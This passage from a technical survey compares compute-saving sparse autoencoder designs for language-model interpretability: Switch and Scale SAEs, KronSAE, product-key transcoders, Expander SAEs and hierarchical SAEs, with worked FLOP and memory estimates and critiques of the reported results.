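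The Switch SAE was compared with an ordinary SAE in two ways. In the FLOP-matched runs, each expert was as wide as the ordinary SAE, so the Switch SAE had more features for about the same arithmetic per token. In the width-matched runs, the experts had 24,576 features in total, so the Switch SAE did much less arithmetic.

| Comparison | Experts | Features per expert | Total features | Result against TopK |
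|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP-matched | 2, 4, 8 | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | better |
| Width-matched | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 1,536 down to 192 | 24,576 | worse |

At equal FLOPs, the Switch SAEs beat all three ordinary designs on both reconstruction error and loss recovered, and adding experts kept improving the results. They also took fewer than 20,000 steps to reach the error that the TopK SAE had reached after 100,000.

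A fivefold cut in training tokens would help more than an encoder that uses less compute, because it also reduces the compute spent running the subject model. But in this comparison, the wider dictionary only had to match the error of one two to eight times narrower. Error depends mostly on common features, and any dictionary still needs billions of tokens to learn a concept that appears once in a billion. Someone who wants a wide dictionary for its rare features should not expect to train it on five times fewer tokens.

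At equal width, none of the Switch SAEs matched the TopK SAE, but they compared well with the older designs. With 16 experts, the Switch SAE beat the Gated SAE on both loss recovered and error, and with 64 it beat the ReLU SAE on both. With 128, it beat the ReLU SAE on loss recovered, and also on error except in an extreme setting where TopK selection had almost no effect because each expert had only 192 features.

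Mudide and colleagues describe that last case as up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per activation. The figure excludes the router, which has to score 128 experts before the chosen one scores its 192 features. That makes 320 scores instead of 24,576, a factor of 77. For a dictionary this small, the square-root rule gives an optimum of 157 experts, so these runs did test a setting close to that optimum, and quality dropped from that of a TopK SAE to roughly that of a ReLU SAE.

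The Switch SAEs did best when k was small. Mudide and colleagues infer that the few features that matter most for a token tend to lie in the same expert. In their scaling runs, with k = 32 and either 8 or 64 experts, Switch SAEs again had lower error for a given amount of compute, but needed more features to reach a given error when trained to convergence. The gap in the number of features needed narrowed as the dictionaries grew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants millions of features.

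Routing reduced quality more on the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks than on the residual stream. The compute savings are calculated rather than measured, since the published training code appears to score every expert and then discard all but one.

### Why experts learn the same features

The toy example shows why a routed SAE reconstructs less accurately than an ordinary SAE of the same width. The subject model combined features 1 and 5, but feature 1 is in expert A and feature 5 is in expert B. Only one expert runs, so the routed SAE can't recover both features, whichever expert the router picks. Expert A's reconstruction, (3.6, 0.6, 0, 0), has a squared error of 7.9, or 20% of the squared length of x, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary SAE.

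Training can repair this if expert A replaces one of its features, say feature 4, with its own copy of feature 5. It then keeps features 1 and 5 at strengths 4 and 3. After the router's weighting, x̂ = (4.95, 1.35, 1.35, 1.35), and the error falls to 3.8%. But the eight entries now hold only seven different features, and no expert has feature 4 for tokens that need it.

Real features combine in the same way. A token might be inside parentheses, in French and part of a contract. The expert that receives it needs features for all three, and every other expert that handles French or contracts needs its own copy of the corresponding feature. Mudide and colleagues found that roughly 5% to 10% of the features in their Switch SAEs were near-duplicates.

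Duplicates on that scale probably account for only part of the lost quality. Reconstruction error falls slowly as a dictionary grows, so removing a tenth of its features should raise the error only a little. The rest of the loss presumably comes from combinations of features that no expert covers, like the toy token before the repair. A count of near-duplicates would miss these combinations as well as partial copies, such as one expert's feature for parentheses in legal text and another's for parentheses in code.

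One remedy is a shared expert that runs on every token and holds the common features. Another is to let several experts run at once.

### Several experts at once

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, took the second approach with a design called Scale SAE. The router picks e experts instead of one, and a single TopK selects among all the features in those experts. The output is the sum of the experts' reconstructions, each multiplied by that expert's router probability. If features 1 and 5 of the toy dictionary belong to different experts, both can now be active on the same token.

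Running more experts takes little compute when the dictionary is wide. With e active experts, the encoder uses 2d(N + eM/N) FLOPs per token. This is lowest at N = √(eM), so the minimum grows only with the square root of e. In the running example, eight active experts would take at least 3.8 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, 2.8 times the minimum for one.

The router's probabilities cause a new problem because they scale the features only after TopK has ranked them by raw score. A selected feature can therefore contribute almost nothing. Suppose both toy experts run. If the router splits its probability evenly, the result is exactly half the ordinary SAE's reconstruction, which the experts could correct by doubling their outputs. With a split of 0.9 to 0.1, feature 1 is multiplied by 0.9 and feature 5 by 0.1, and no fixed correction works for tokens with different splits.

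Scale SAE also changes how each expert's encoder learns. Xu and colleagues split the encoder matrix W into the average of its rows, W̄, and each row's deviation from that average, and then enlarge the deviations:

Ŵ = W̄ + (1 + ω)(W − W̄)

The factor ω is learned. For example, an expert might have two features with encoder rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.8. Their average is (0.9, 0.3). With ω = 1, the rows become (1.1, −0.3) and (0.7, 0.9), and the similarity falls to 0.38, so the two features respond to more distinct activations.

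Xu and colleagues call this feature scaling and compare it to sharpening an image. In their runs, ω always settled at a positive value, and it was larger when more experts were active. The change doesn't expand what the encoder can compute, since ordinary training could have arrived at the matrix Ŵ directly, so any benefit must come from making such matrices easier to find.

They tested the design on the same layer of GPT-2 small, also for 100,000 steps. They divided 24,576 features among 64, 128 or 256 experts, with two, four or eight active respectively, so every version scored 768 features per token. On general web text, Scale SAE had 37% lower error than the best baseline at k = 32, 42% lower at k = 64 and 43% lower at k = 128. The abstract reports a smaller reduction in error of 24% relative to earlier routed SAEs, and a 99% reduction in redundancy. They measure redundancy as the share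 of features whose cosine similarity to some other feature exceeds 0.9.

On biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions, a plain TopK SAE recovered slightly more of the subject model's loss than Scale SAE when k was 4 or less. Scale SAE did better when k was 8 or more. Its features also scored higher when Llama 3 judged whether new passages fitted the pattern in a feature's strongest examples.

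Most of the improvement came from going from one active expert to two. Runs with a single expert had high error and unstable training, while those with more gave similar results. Runs with sixteen active experts did badly at some sparsity levels until feature scaling reduced their error by an average of 10.9%. However, the number of candidate features also grew with the number of active experts in these tests. In a dictionary with 64 experts, each active expert adds 384 candidates, so using two doubles the number of features searched.

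Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence that the experts specialize by passing 1,500 past-tense verbs through the dictionaries. The verbs spread evenly over all the experts when one expert was active per token, but a small group of experts handled most of them when several were active.

Several experts supplied the features that fired on "apples" in a sentence about fruit. Expert 0 supplied features for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits, while expert 61 supplied one for words ending in "s". A Switch SAE would have needed all of these features in one expert. The experts were still far from fully specialized, since expert 0 covered both grammar and plants, and expert 50 supplied two features for Apple the company.

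### Does routing beat an ordinary SAE of equal cost?

Xu and colleagues also reported that the Switch SAE did not beat an ordinary TopK SAE at equal FLOPs, even though it had 32 times as many features. Mudide and colleagues had found a clear advantage for the Switch SAE at equal FLOPs on the same layer of the same model, but the two groups compared dictionaries of very different sizes.

| | Mudide and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
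|---|---|---|
| Features in the ordinary TopK SAE | 24,576 | 768 |
| Ordinary SAE's features per dimension | 32 | 1 |
| Experts in the Switch SAE | 2, 4, 8 | 32 |
| Features per expert | 24,576 | 768 |
| Total features in the Switch SAE | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,576 |
| Better at equal FLOPs | Switch | TopK, or no clear difference |

Xu and colleagues compare a routed dictionary of 24,576 features with an ordinary SAE that uses the same number of FLOPs. This is a fair way to match compute, but it means comparing very small searches. The ordinary SAE has only 768 features for 768 dimensions, which makes it an odd baseline. A dictionary no wider than the activation cannot undo superposition, so nobody would use one to study GPT-2.

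Duplication should also hurt small experts most. Suppose every expert needs its own copy of the same 500 common features. The duplicates would take up 63% of the 24,576 entries in Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE, but less than 2% of the 196,608 entries in Mudide and colleagues' version with eight experts. The two findings are therefore compatible, because routing helps when each expert can hold the common features with plenty of room left over, and it may not help when those features fill most of the expert.

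The two sets of results still conflict somewhat. Mudide and colleagues' width-matched runs included a Switch SAE with the same shape as Xu and colleagues' baseline, 32 experts of 768 features. Even with 64 smaller experts, their Switch SAE had lower error than a ReLU SAE with 24,576 features. If Xu and colleagues are right that a TopK SAE with 768 features does at least as well as the 32-expert version, it should also beat a ReLU SAE 32 times its width. That is possible, because the L1 penalty holds ReLU SAEs back, but it would be surprising. It is more likely that Xu and colleagues' Switch baseline was poorly tuned, which the instability of their single-expert runs also suggests.

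"Beyond Redundancy" also leaves out the router when it matches FLOPs. A Scale SAE with 256 experts computes 256 router scores on top of its 768 feature scores, a third more than the ordinary SAE it is matched against. That difference is too small to explain an error reduction of around 40%. A more serious omission is the lack of a comparison with an ordinary SAE that has 24,576 features. Without it, the results show that Scale SAE improves on other designs that save compute, but not how close it comes to the wide ordinary SAE it is meant to replace.

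Later work has not settled this question. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained Switch SAEs with eight experts on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a larger model than GPT-2 small. They tested an encoder that uses less compute inside each expert, and it matched the original encoder in most configurations, but they did not compare the Switch SAE with an ordinary SAE at equal FLOPs. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) reuse the router inside a mixture-of-experts subject model instead of training one for the SAE, but they have not yet compared the two kinds of router over the same experts. Some hierarchical dictionaries instead use a parent feature that determines whether its own small group of features is scored.

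For a dictionary as wide as the running example, expert size is a reason to use far fewer experts than the square-root optimum. With 4,096 experts, each would have half a feature per dimension, even fewer than in Xu and colleagues' unsuccessful Switch SAE, and copying 500 common features into every expert would waste 12% of the dictionary. The waste would be worse for a larger subject model, which probably has many more than 500 common features. With 128 experts, each would have 16 features per dimension, much closer to the conditions in which Mudide and colleagues found an advantage, and the same copying would waste 0.4%. Using 128 experts would still give nearly all of the available saving in compute.

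## Can the encoder be built from smaller pieces?

A router limits each token to the features in the experts it is sent to. Three other designs keep every feature available to every token and reduce the compute needed to score them. KronSAE and product-key transcoders compute each feature's score from two small detectors, each shared by many features. Expander SAEs give each feature its own weights but connect it to only a few of the activation's d coordinates.

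### KronSAE: features as pairs of detectors

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*, introduced KronSAE, the cheaper encoder that they also placed inside Switch SAEs. It divides the M features into h groups, called heads. Each head has m detectors of one kind and n of another, and each detector is an ordinary encoder row with d weights:

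p = ReLU(Px), q = ReLU(Qx)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Every pair (i, j) of detectors, one of each kind, defines a feature with the score

z_ij = √(p_i q_j).

This rule is called mAND because the score is above zero only if both detectors fire. Together the heads have h(m + n) detectors and M = hmn features. TopK then picks the k largest of the M scores, and the decoder works as before.

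For example, if one head has m = n = 4 and a token produces p = (4, 0, 1, 0) and q = (0, 9, 0, 1), the 16 features have the following scores.

| | q₁ = 0 | q₂ = 9 | q₃ = 0 | q₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ = 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| p₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p₃ = 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| p₄ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary encoder needs 16 dot products with the activation to score 16 features, but this head needs eight. Filling in the grid takes one multiplication and one square root per feature, which is negligible next to a dot product with thousands of terms. In general, the encoder does (m + n)/mn of the usual arithmetic. That is three-quarters for m = 2 and n = 4, half for m = n = 4, and a quarter for m = n = 8.

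In the running example (d = 8,192, M = 2²⁴, k = 64), heads with m = n = 4 reduce the encoder's compute from 2.7 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. The parameters and their optimizer state shrink only from 4.4 TB to 3.3 TB, because the decoder keeps its full size. The memory for feature scores stays the same, because the published code writes out all M scores before TopK.

The grid also shows that this encoder cannot score its features independently. The scores of features (1, 2) and (3, 4) multiply to 6 × 1 = 6, and those of the mixed pairs (1, 4) and (3, 2) multiply to 2 × 3 = 6. The two products are equal for any values of p and q. If the subject model represents only the concepts behind (1, 2) and (3, 4) from this head, at least one mixed feature must still score as high as the weaker real one. Unless there is a tie, TopK therefore cannot keep both real features without also keeping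 a false one. An ordinary encoder can score each feature independently, but it bases each score on one weighted sum, so strong evidence for one condition can make up for the absence of another, which mAND rules out.

In one head of a KronSAE trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B, one detector fired on three unrelated things: the suffix "-like", geographical directions, and spiritual matters. Pairing it with another detector mostly narrowed this to one of the three. Paired with a detector for comparisons, it produced a feature for "-like" analogies, and paired with one for regional terms, it produced a feature for directions. But paired with a detector for specific names and abbreviations, it produced a feature for steroids and hormones, which neither detector's description suggests.

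### How much quality KronSAE loses

The current version of the KronSAE paper covers dictionaries of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ features, trained on 250 million tokens from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. KronSAE cut the encoder's FLOPs by over 40% while reducing explained variance by less than 1%. Kurochkin and colleagues now present the FLOP reduction as a side benefit, but it was the main point of the first version.

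The first version also reported better reconstruction, but in a comparison more favorable to KronSAE. It matched total FLOPs, so KronSAE trained on more tokens than the ordinary TopK SAE, about twice as many for m = n = 4. When the ordinary SAE trained on 100 million tokens, KronSAE explained up to 4.3% more variance. The advantage fell to 0.8% at 500 million tokens and disappeared at a billion, presumably because extra data matters less in a longer run.

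That FLOP count leaves out the subject model. Running Qwen2.5-1.5B up to layer 14, the source of the activations, takes about 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, while an ordinary encoder with 65,536 features takes 2 × 10⁸. Each extra token therefore takes far more compute than the smaller encoder saves, unless the team has already stored the activations on disk.

Larger heads reduce the encoder's arithmetic more but reconstruct less well. With a billion training tokens, a 32,768-feature dictionary explained 83.4% of the variance with m = 2 and n = 4, and 82.2% with m = 4 and n = 8. A 65,536-feature dictionary with the larger heads explained 83.5%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the 32,768-feature dictionary with the smaller heads. Both need 24,576 detectors, so the encoder computes the same number of dot products. Replacing the square root with a plain product p_i q_j lowered explained variance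 by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

A test on Pythia, a family of small open models, went much further, with 262,144 features in 512 heads (m = 8, n = 64). At these settings the encoder needs only a seventh of the usual dot products. On the 410-million-parameter model, KronSAE explained 84.6% of the variance and an ordinary SAE explained 84.7%. On the two smaller models, KronSAE was 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points behind. However, the ordinary SAE was a weak baseline. On the two smaller models it did slightly worse with 262,144 features than with 65,536, probably because 125 million training tokens were too few for it to use the extra width.

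KronSAE reduces feature absorption, which occurs when, for example, a feature for words starting with L does not fire on "lion" because a lion feature fires instead. On Pythia-1.4B, KronSAE cut the absorption score from 0.445 to 0.244 at k = 16 and from 0.233 to 0.129 at k = 32. At k = 128 and above, both designs scored close to zero. Kurochkin and colleagues attribute the reduction to the AND rule, which makes a feature fire mainly when two concepts are both present, and to the separation into heads, which makes it harder for a feature in one head to take over from one in another.

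KronSAE's encoder can be combined with other SAE designs. In a Switch SAE, each expert receives an equal share of the heads, so the savings multiply. With eight experts and m = n = 4, encoding in the running example would take 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, a sixteenth of the dense figure. A Matryoshka SAE also trains the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, so the only added constraint is that no head may cross the boundary between nested parts. KronSAE's encoder also lowered absorption in a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 features.

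It does not combine well with JumpReLU, the learned-threshold alternative to TopK. At 50 active features per token, combining the two lowered explained variance from 84.0% to 81.7%. Kurochkin and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of m, n and h can cancel both the savings and the gains in quality. They tested only subject models with fewer than three billion parameters, so no one knows which settings would suit a frontier model.

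### Product keys: one grid for the whole dictionary

KronSAE saves little because its heads are small. A single head holding the whole dictionary would need only 2√M detectors, √M on each side. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) used this arrangement to look up entries in a very large memory inside a neural network, and EleutherAI applied it to transcoders.

In a product-key transcoder, two small encoders each read the activation and produce √M scores, a and b. Feature (i, j) scores a_i + b_j, with negative sums set to zero. Suppose there are 16 features, k = 2, a = (5, 1, 4, 0) and b = (2, 6, 0, 3). The search takes three TopK steps:

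1. Keep the two largest entries of a, which are a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 4.
2. Keep the two largest entries of b, which are b₂ = 6 and b₄ = 3.
3. Add them in all k² = 4 combinations, which gives 11, 8, 10 and 7, and keep the two largest sums. The active features are (1, 2) and (3, 2).

The result is exactly what a search of all 16 sums would give. If a₂ is not among the two largest entries of a, then any feature (2, j) has a smaller sum than the two features that pair b_j with those entries. The same argument works for any k.

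Product keys need no index, whereas fast methods for general-purpose similarity search, an obvious alternative, search an index built from the entries. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) points out that training keeps changing the entries, so the index would need constant rebuilding.

KronSAE and product keys are at opposite ends of a range. The table shows the running example for different numbers of heads, with m = n throughout.

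| Heads | Detectors per side | Total detectors | Encoder FLOPs per token | Parameters with optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (dense) | – | 16.8 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 TB |
| 1,048,576 | 4 | 8.4 million | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 TB |
| 16,384 | 32 | 1.0 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 TB |
| 256 | 256 | 131,072 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2.2 TB |
| 1 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2.2 TB |

A single head needs only as much arithmetic as the minimum for a Switch SAE, but it searches the whole dictionary instead of one expert. Each token needs 8,192 detector outputs and 4,096 candidate sums, so at two bytes per number, the scores for a batch of 131,072 tokens take 3.2 GB, compared with 4.4 TB for the dense encoder. Parameter memory can't fall below half its original size because the decoder still has a full column for every feature.

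The drawback is a much more constrained encoder. Mixed pairs cause the same trouble as in KronSAE, since the scores of (1, 2) and (3, 4) always have the same sum as those of (1, 4) and (3, 2). With a million heads and features placed at random, two of a token's 64 active features would share a head on only about 0.2% of tokens, whereas with one head, all 2,016 pairs of active features share it. Adding detector scores also lets one very strong detector lift its whole row of features into the top k, even if their other detectors barely respond.

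EleutherAI tested the design by training skip transcoders on three layers of the 135-million-parameter SmolLM 2 language model. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposed skip transcoders, which add a direct path from input to output, made of one matrix and an offset, alongside the sparse features. The product-key versions had 32 to 512 features per input dimension, and the ordinary ones had 16 to 128. EleutherAI trained each one on 300 million tokens.

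At equal width, the product-key version trained faster but had a higher error. It could have up to four times as many features as an ordinary transcoder and still finish sooner, and at some sizes the extra features let it reach the same error in less time. But at 512 times the input dimension, product-key transcoders took longer to train than ordinary ones with lower error. The training curves suggested that more data would not close the gap. The results also varied between layers, and EleutherAI was unsure whether product keys were worth using.

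Memory accounts for part of the slowdown. The batch had to shrink to 16 text sequences at a width of 128 times the input dimension, just as it did for an ordinary transcoder, then to 4 at 256 times and 2 at 512 times. This design should need little memory for scores, but the training schedule probably prevented that saving. The runs started with k at four times the input dimension, or 2,304 for this model, and lowered it gradually over the first four-fifths of training. Even in the widest transcoder, each small encoder has only about 540 rows. As long as k is larger than that, every feature is a candidate and the search skips nothing. These timings may therefore understate what product keys would save with k fixed at a small value, although a different schedule would not make the encoder any more expressive.

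To test how interpretable the features were, EleutherAI had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations for 200 random features from each transcoder and then use those explanations to predict where the features fire. Product-key features scored slightly higher at every size. Features that share a detector also tended to have similar explanations, so the grid groups related features without any extra training objective.

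### Expander SAEs: features that read a few coordinates

Even with product keys, the decoder in the running example takes up 2.2 TB. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shrinks the decoder as well. Each feature's decoder column can be nonzero in only s of the d coordinates, picked at random before training. The encoder is the transposed decoder, so each feature reads from the same s coordinates it writes to. Scoring all the features takes 2Ms FLOPs per token instead of 2Md, and the SAE learns Ms weights instead of 2Md.

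With s = 28 in the running example, the encoder would take 9.4 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token. The weights and optimizer state would take up 7.5 GB and the list of chosen coordinates another 1.9 GB, so a dictionary that otherwise needs 55 GPUs would fit on one. TopK still ranks M scores per token, so a large batch would have to be processed in pieces.

The expander encoder used fewer operations than the dense one but ran more slowly. On an Nvidia A10G GPU, with d = 512 and 4,096 features, the expander encoder with s = 7 processed 1.8 million tokens per second, compared with 2.2 million for the dense one. The sparse encoder has to read numbers from scattered places in memory, while GPUs are built for dense multiplication.

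The restriction on directions is severe. In the toy dictionary from the first section, feature 5 points along (½, ½, ½, ½). With s = 2, the closest available direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.71. For a direction spread evenly over d coordinates, the best possible similarity is √(s/d), which is only 0.06 for s = 7 and d = 2,048. An expander SAE therefore needs several features to reproduce a concept, unless the concept lies along a few coordinates.

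The most compressed test was on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, with 16,384 features and k = 64. The expander decoder had 114,688 learned weights, 293 times fewer than the dense SAE's 33.6 million. It recovered 0.828 of the subject model's loss, which is 84% of the 0.983 that the dense SAE recovered.

The expander SAE's score of 0.828 sounds better than it is, because the baseline is a model with zeroed activations. Qwen's loss is 2.29 with its own activations and 15.98 with zeros. The dense SAE's score of 0.983 therefore means a loss of about 2.5, and the expander SAE's 0.828 means about 4.6. The intact model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 10 equally likely tokens. That number rises to 12 with the dense SAE and to about 100 with the expander SAE.

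### What the control experiments found

A simpler way to reduce the number of weights is to train a dense SAE with fewer features. Mendoza-Smith compared the two approaches using the same number of decoder weights for each. The table shows the loss recovered at layer 12 of two models.

| SAE | Decoder weights compared with full dense | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, s = 7 | 293 times fewer | 0.828 | 0.608 |
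| Expander, s = 30 | 68 times fewer | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| Dense, 240 features | 68 times fewer | 0.906 | 0.767 |
| Expander, s = 102 | 20 times fewer | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| Dense, 816 features | 20 times fewer | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Dense, 16,384 features | same | 0.983 | 0.958 |

The small dense SAE scored higher in every case, although on Pythia-70M the expander had been ahead by 0.10 to 0.21. A dictionary with 240 entries cannot list the concepts in a language model, so its good score mostly shows how little we can learn about features from loss recovered. But it also means the expander's 16,384 features give it no advantage on this measure. At s = 7 the matching dense SAE would have only 56 features, fewer than k, so Mendoza-Smith left that comparison out.

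Part of the gap comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. A slower method, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, readjusting all the strengths at each step. In the toy example, TopK dropped feature 2 from an activation built from feature 1 at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 2. Matching pursuit picks feature 1 first, which leaves (0, 2, 0, 0), and then picks feature 2. On the expander SAEs with s = 7, matching pursuit raised the loss recovered from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama. When both used matching pursuit, the 240-feature dense SAE and the expander with s = 30 performed almost equally. At s = 102, the dense SAE still led on Llama by 0.880 to 0.798. Matching pursuit ran 135 times slower than the encoder in the smaller Pythia-70M setting, so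 it is useful for analysis after training rather than for training.

Ordinary SAEs have this weakness too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that one matrix followed by TopK is not expressive enough to find the best sparse code, even when the dictionary is right. It proposes a five-step encoder in which each step corrects the scores using the features chosen in the previous step. The correction needs an additional learned matrix with one row and one column per feature. In the running example, a full matrix of this kind would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, about 2,000 times as many as the encoder, so at large widths it is hard to improve the encoding while also reducing the resources it needs.

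Another control tested whether features need to read different sets of coordinates. Mendoza-Smith divided the coordinates of Pythia-70M into blocks and made all the features in a block read the same coordinates. With s = 200, dead features rose from 0.7% to 6.2% and reconstruction got much worse, but this is an extreme case because only two blocks of 200 fit into 512 coordinates. With s = 7 and s = 50, where the savings are larger, shared blocks gave slightly lower reconstruction error than random sets. Reading different sets seems to matter mainly when each feature reads a large part of the activation.

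Choosing the coordinates well helps more. One version started from a trained dense SAE, kept the s largest weights in each decoder column, and trained those further. It beat random coordinates at every s tested, but it requires training the dense SAE first, so it can't be used when the dense SAE is too large to train.

All these SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with 250 million in the KronSAE tests. On layer 24 of Qwen, a dense SAE with 816 features even had lower error than one with 16,384. Mendoza-Smith takes this as a sign that the activations there vary in relatively few directions, but too little training data could have the same effect. A dense SAE trained on enough data might therefore outperform the expander by more than these results suggest.

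### What the identifiability theorem covers

Mendoza-Smith also proves that, under certain conditions, an activation has only one explanation in terms of k features. First, any set of up to 2k features must touch at least (1 − ε)s different coordinates per feature, so that the randomly chosen coordinates rarely overlap. A connection pattern with this property is called an expander graph, hence the name. The second condition concerns the learned weights. When each decoder column is scaled to length 1, β is √s times the largest absolute weight in any column. If the weights within each column are all equally large, β is 1.

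By the theorem, if 2β²ε < 1, two different codes with at most k active features each cannot produce the same activation. The difference between two such codes involves at most 2k features, and since most of these touch separate coordinates, their contributions cannot cancel completely.

The guarantee assumes that the activation is an exact sum of k dictionary features. It does not show whether the encoder will find the unique code, or whether training will find features that match the subject model's concepts. A stricter condition, β²ε(2k + 1) < 1, ensures that matching pursuit picks the right features, again assuming no noise.

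Neither condition held in the trained Pythia-70M SAEs that Mendoza-Smith checked, and some were far from meeting the first. With k = 64 and s = 50, a set of 128 features would need 6,400 separate coordinates to avoid all collisions, but the activation has only 512. So ε is at least 0.92, and 2β²ε is at least 1.84 even with equal weights. With s = 7, ε is at least 0.43, which would satisfy the first condition only if the weights were almost equal and there were as few collisions as possible. Mendoza-Smith offers the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for these SAEs.

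The features also became harder to interpret at the highest compression. Two language models rated 25 features from each of three Pythia-70M SAEs for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The dense SAE averaged 3.59, the expander with s = 200 averaged 3.72, and the expander with s = 7 averaged 2.83. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but s = 200 reduces the decoder weights by a factor of only 2.6.

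## Do hierarchical and Matryoshka dictionaries save compute?

Researchers describe two different designs as hierarchical, but only one reduces the compute needed for encoding. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), which gives each general feature its own small dictionary of more specific features. The encoder skips that dictionary when the general feature is inactive. A Matryoshka SAE is an ordinary flat dictionary trained so that the first part of its feature list can reconstruct activations on its own. Its encoder still scores every feature on every token. Both designs address a weakness of wide dictionaries, which tend to lose general concepts as they gain specific ones.

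### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In feature splitting, a general feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For example, separate features for algebra and geometry might replace a feature for mathematics. Feature absorption, a term from *A is for Absorption* (2024), is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) found a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a 300-feature SAE, one feature fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The closest match in a 1,000-feature SAE often didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features in the larger SAE.

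The pressure to use few features causes both problems. Suppose the subject model represents "Lily" as the sum of a direction for female words and a direction specific to Lily. A faithful dictionary needs two active features to reconstruct this sum, but a dictionary that stores the sum as a single feature needs only one, which leaves room for another among the k allowed. The reconstruction still includes the female direction, but a researcher can no longer see it by looking at which features fired.

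Children can also merge into their parent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) gives a formula for when merging lowers the training loss, if the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active feature. Suppose a token involves c children of one parent, and each child differs from the shared family direction by α. Using all c children adds a penalty of λc and leaves no error. Using the parent alone adds a penalty of λ and leaves an error of cα², so it gives a lower loss when λ > α²c/(c − 1). With two children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang tested the prediction on SAEs for Pythia-160m, using families of related words. On families held out from the initial analysis, the gap between parent and child decoder columns followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

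Training does not always find the best possible code, however. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data, most of it containing features that occurred only alongside a parent. None of the SAEs merged a parent with its child, and none recovered all 256 true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times the true density of active features. Absorption in language models is well documented, but this result weakens explanations of it that assume trained SAEs reach the best possible code.

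Splitting also affects how many new concepts a larger dictionary gains for the extra compute. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. An ordinary encoder does as much arithmetic for a finer version of a known concept as for a new one.

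### One token's path through a hierarchical SAE

The H-SAE follows a pattern earlier research found in language models. The representation of "corgi" is roughly the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing directions for all breeds lie in a space of only a few dimensions.

Each top-level feature, or parent, therefore has its own child dictionary, which works in a space of s dimensions:

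x̂ = Σ_j [ z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x) ], summed over the k parents with the largest scores

Here z_j is the parent's score and d_j is its decoder column. The matrix V_j reduces the activation from d numbers to s, SAE_j is the child dictionary, and U_j turns the child dictionary's output back into d numbers. Only one child per parent can be active.

For example, let d = 4, s = 2 and k = 1. The parents are "dog", with direction (1, 0, 0, 0), and "city", with direction (0, 0, 0, 1). The dog dictionary works on the second and third coordinates and has three children: corgi at (1, 0), greyhound at (−0.5, 0.87) and shih tzu at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is x = (5, 2, 0, 0).

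1. The top-level encoder scores "dog" at 5 and "city" at 0, and keeps "dog".
2. V_dog picks out the second and third coordinates, which are (2, 0).
3. The dog dictionary scores corgi at 2 and the other two breeds at −1, and keeps corgi.
4. U_dog turns the child's output into (0, 2, 0, 0). Adding the parent's (5, 0, 0, 0) gives x̂ = (5, 2, 0, 0), an exact reconstruction.

The children of "city" are not used. As in a Switch SAE, a router chooses which small dictionary runs, but here the router is a set of features that a person can interpret. To keep the parents meaningful, Muchane and colleagues add 0.1 times the parents' own reconstruction error to the loss.

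### Why the top level dominates the cost

In the running example (d = 8,192, M = 2²⁴ and 64 active features), an H-SAE could have 2²⁰ parents with 16 children each, or 16.8 million children in total. With k = 32, each token uses 32 parents and 32 children. Muchane and colleagues used s = 4 for dictionaries of 16 children. If m_top is the number of parents and m_low is the number of children per parent, the forward pass requires the following arithmetic.

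| Step | Formula | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Score all parents | 2 m_top d | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Project into 32 child spaces | 2ksd | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
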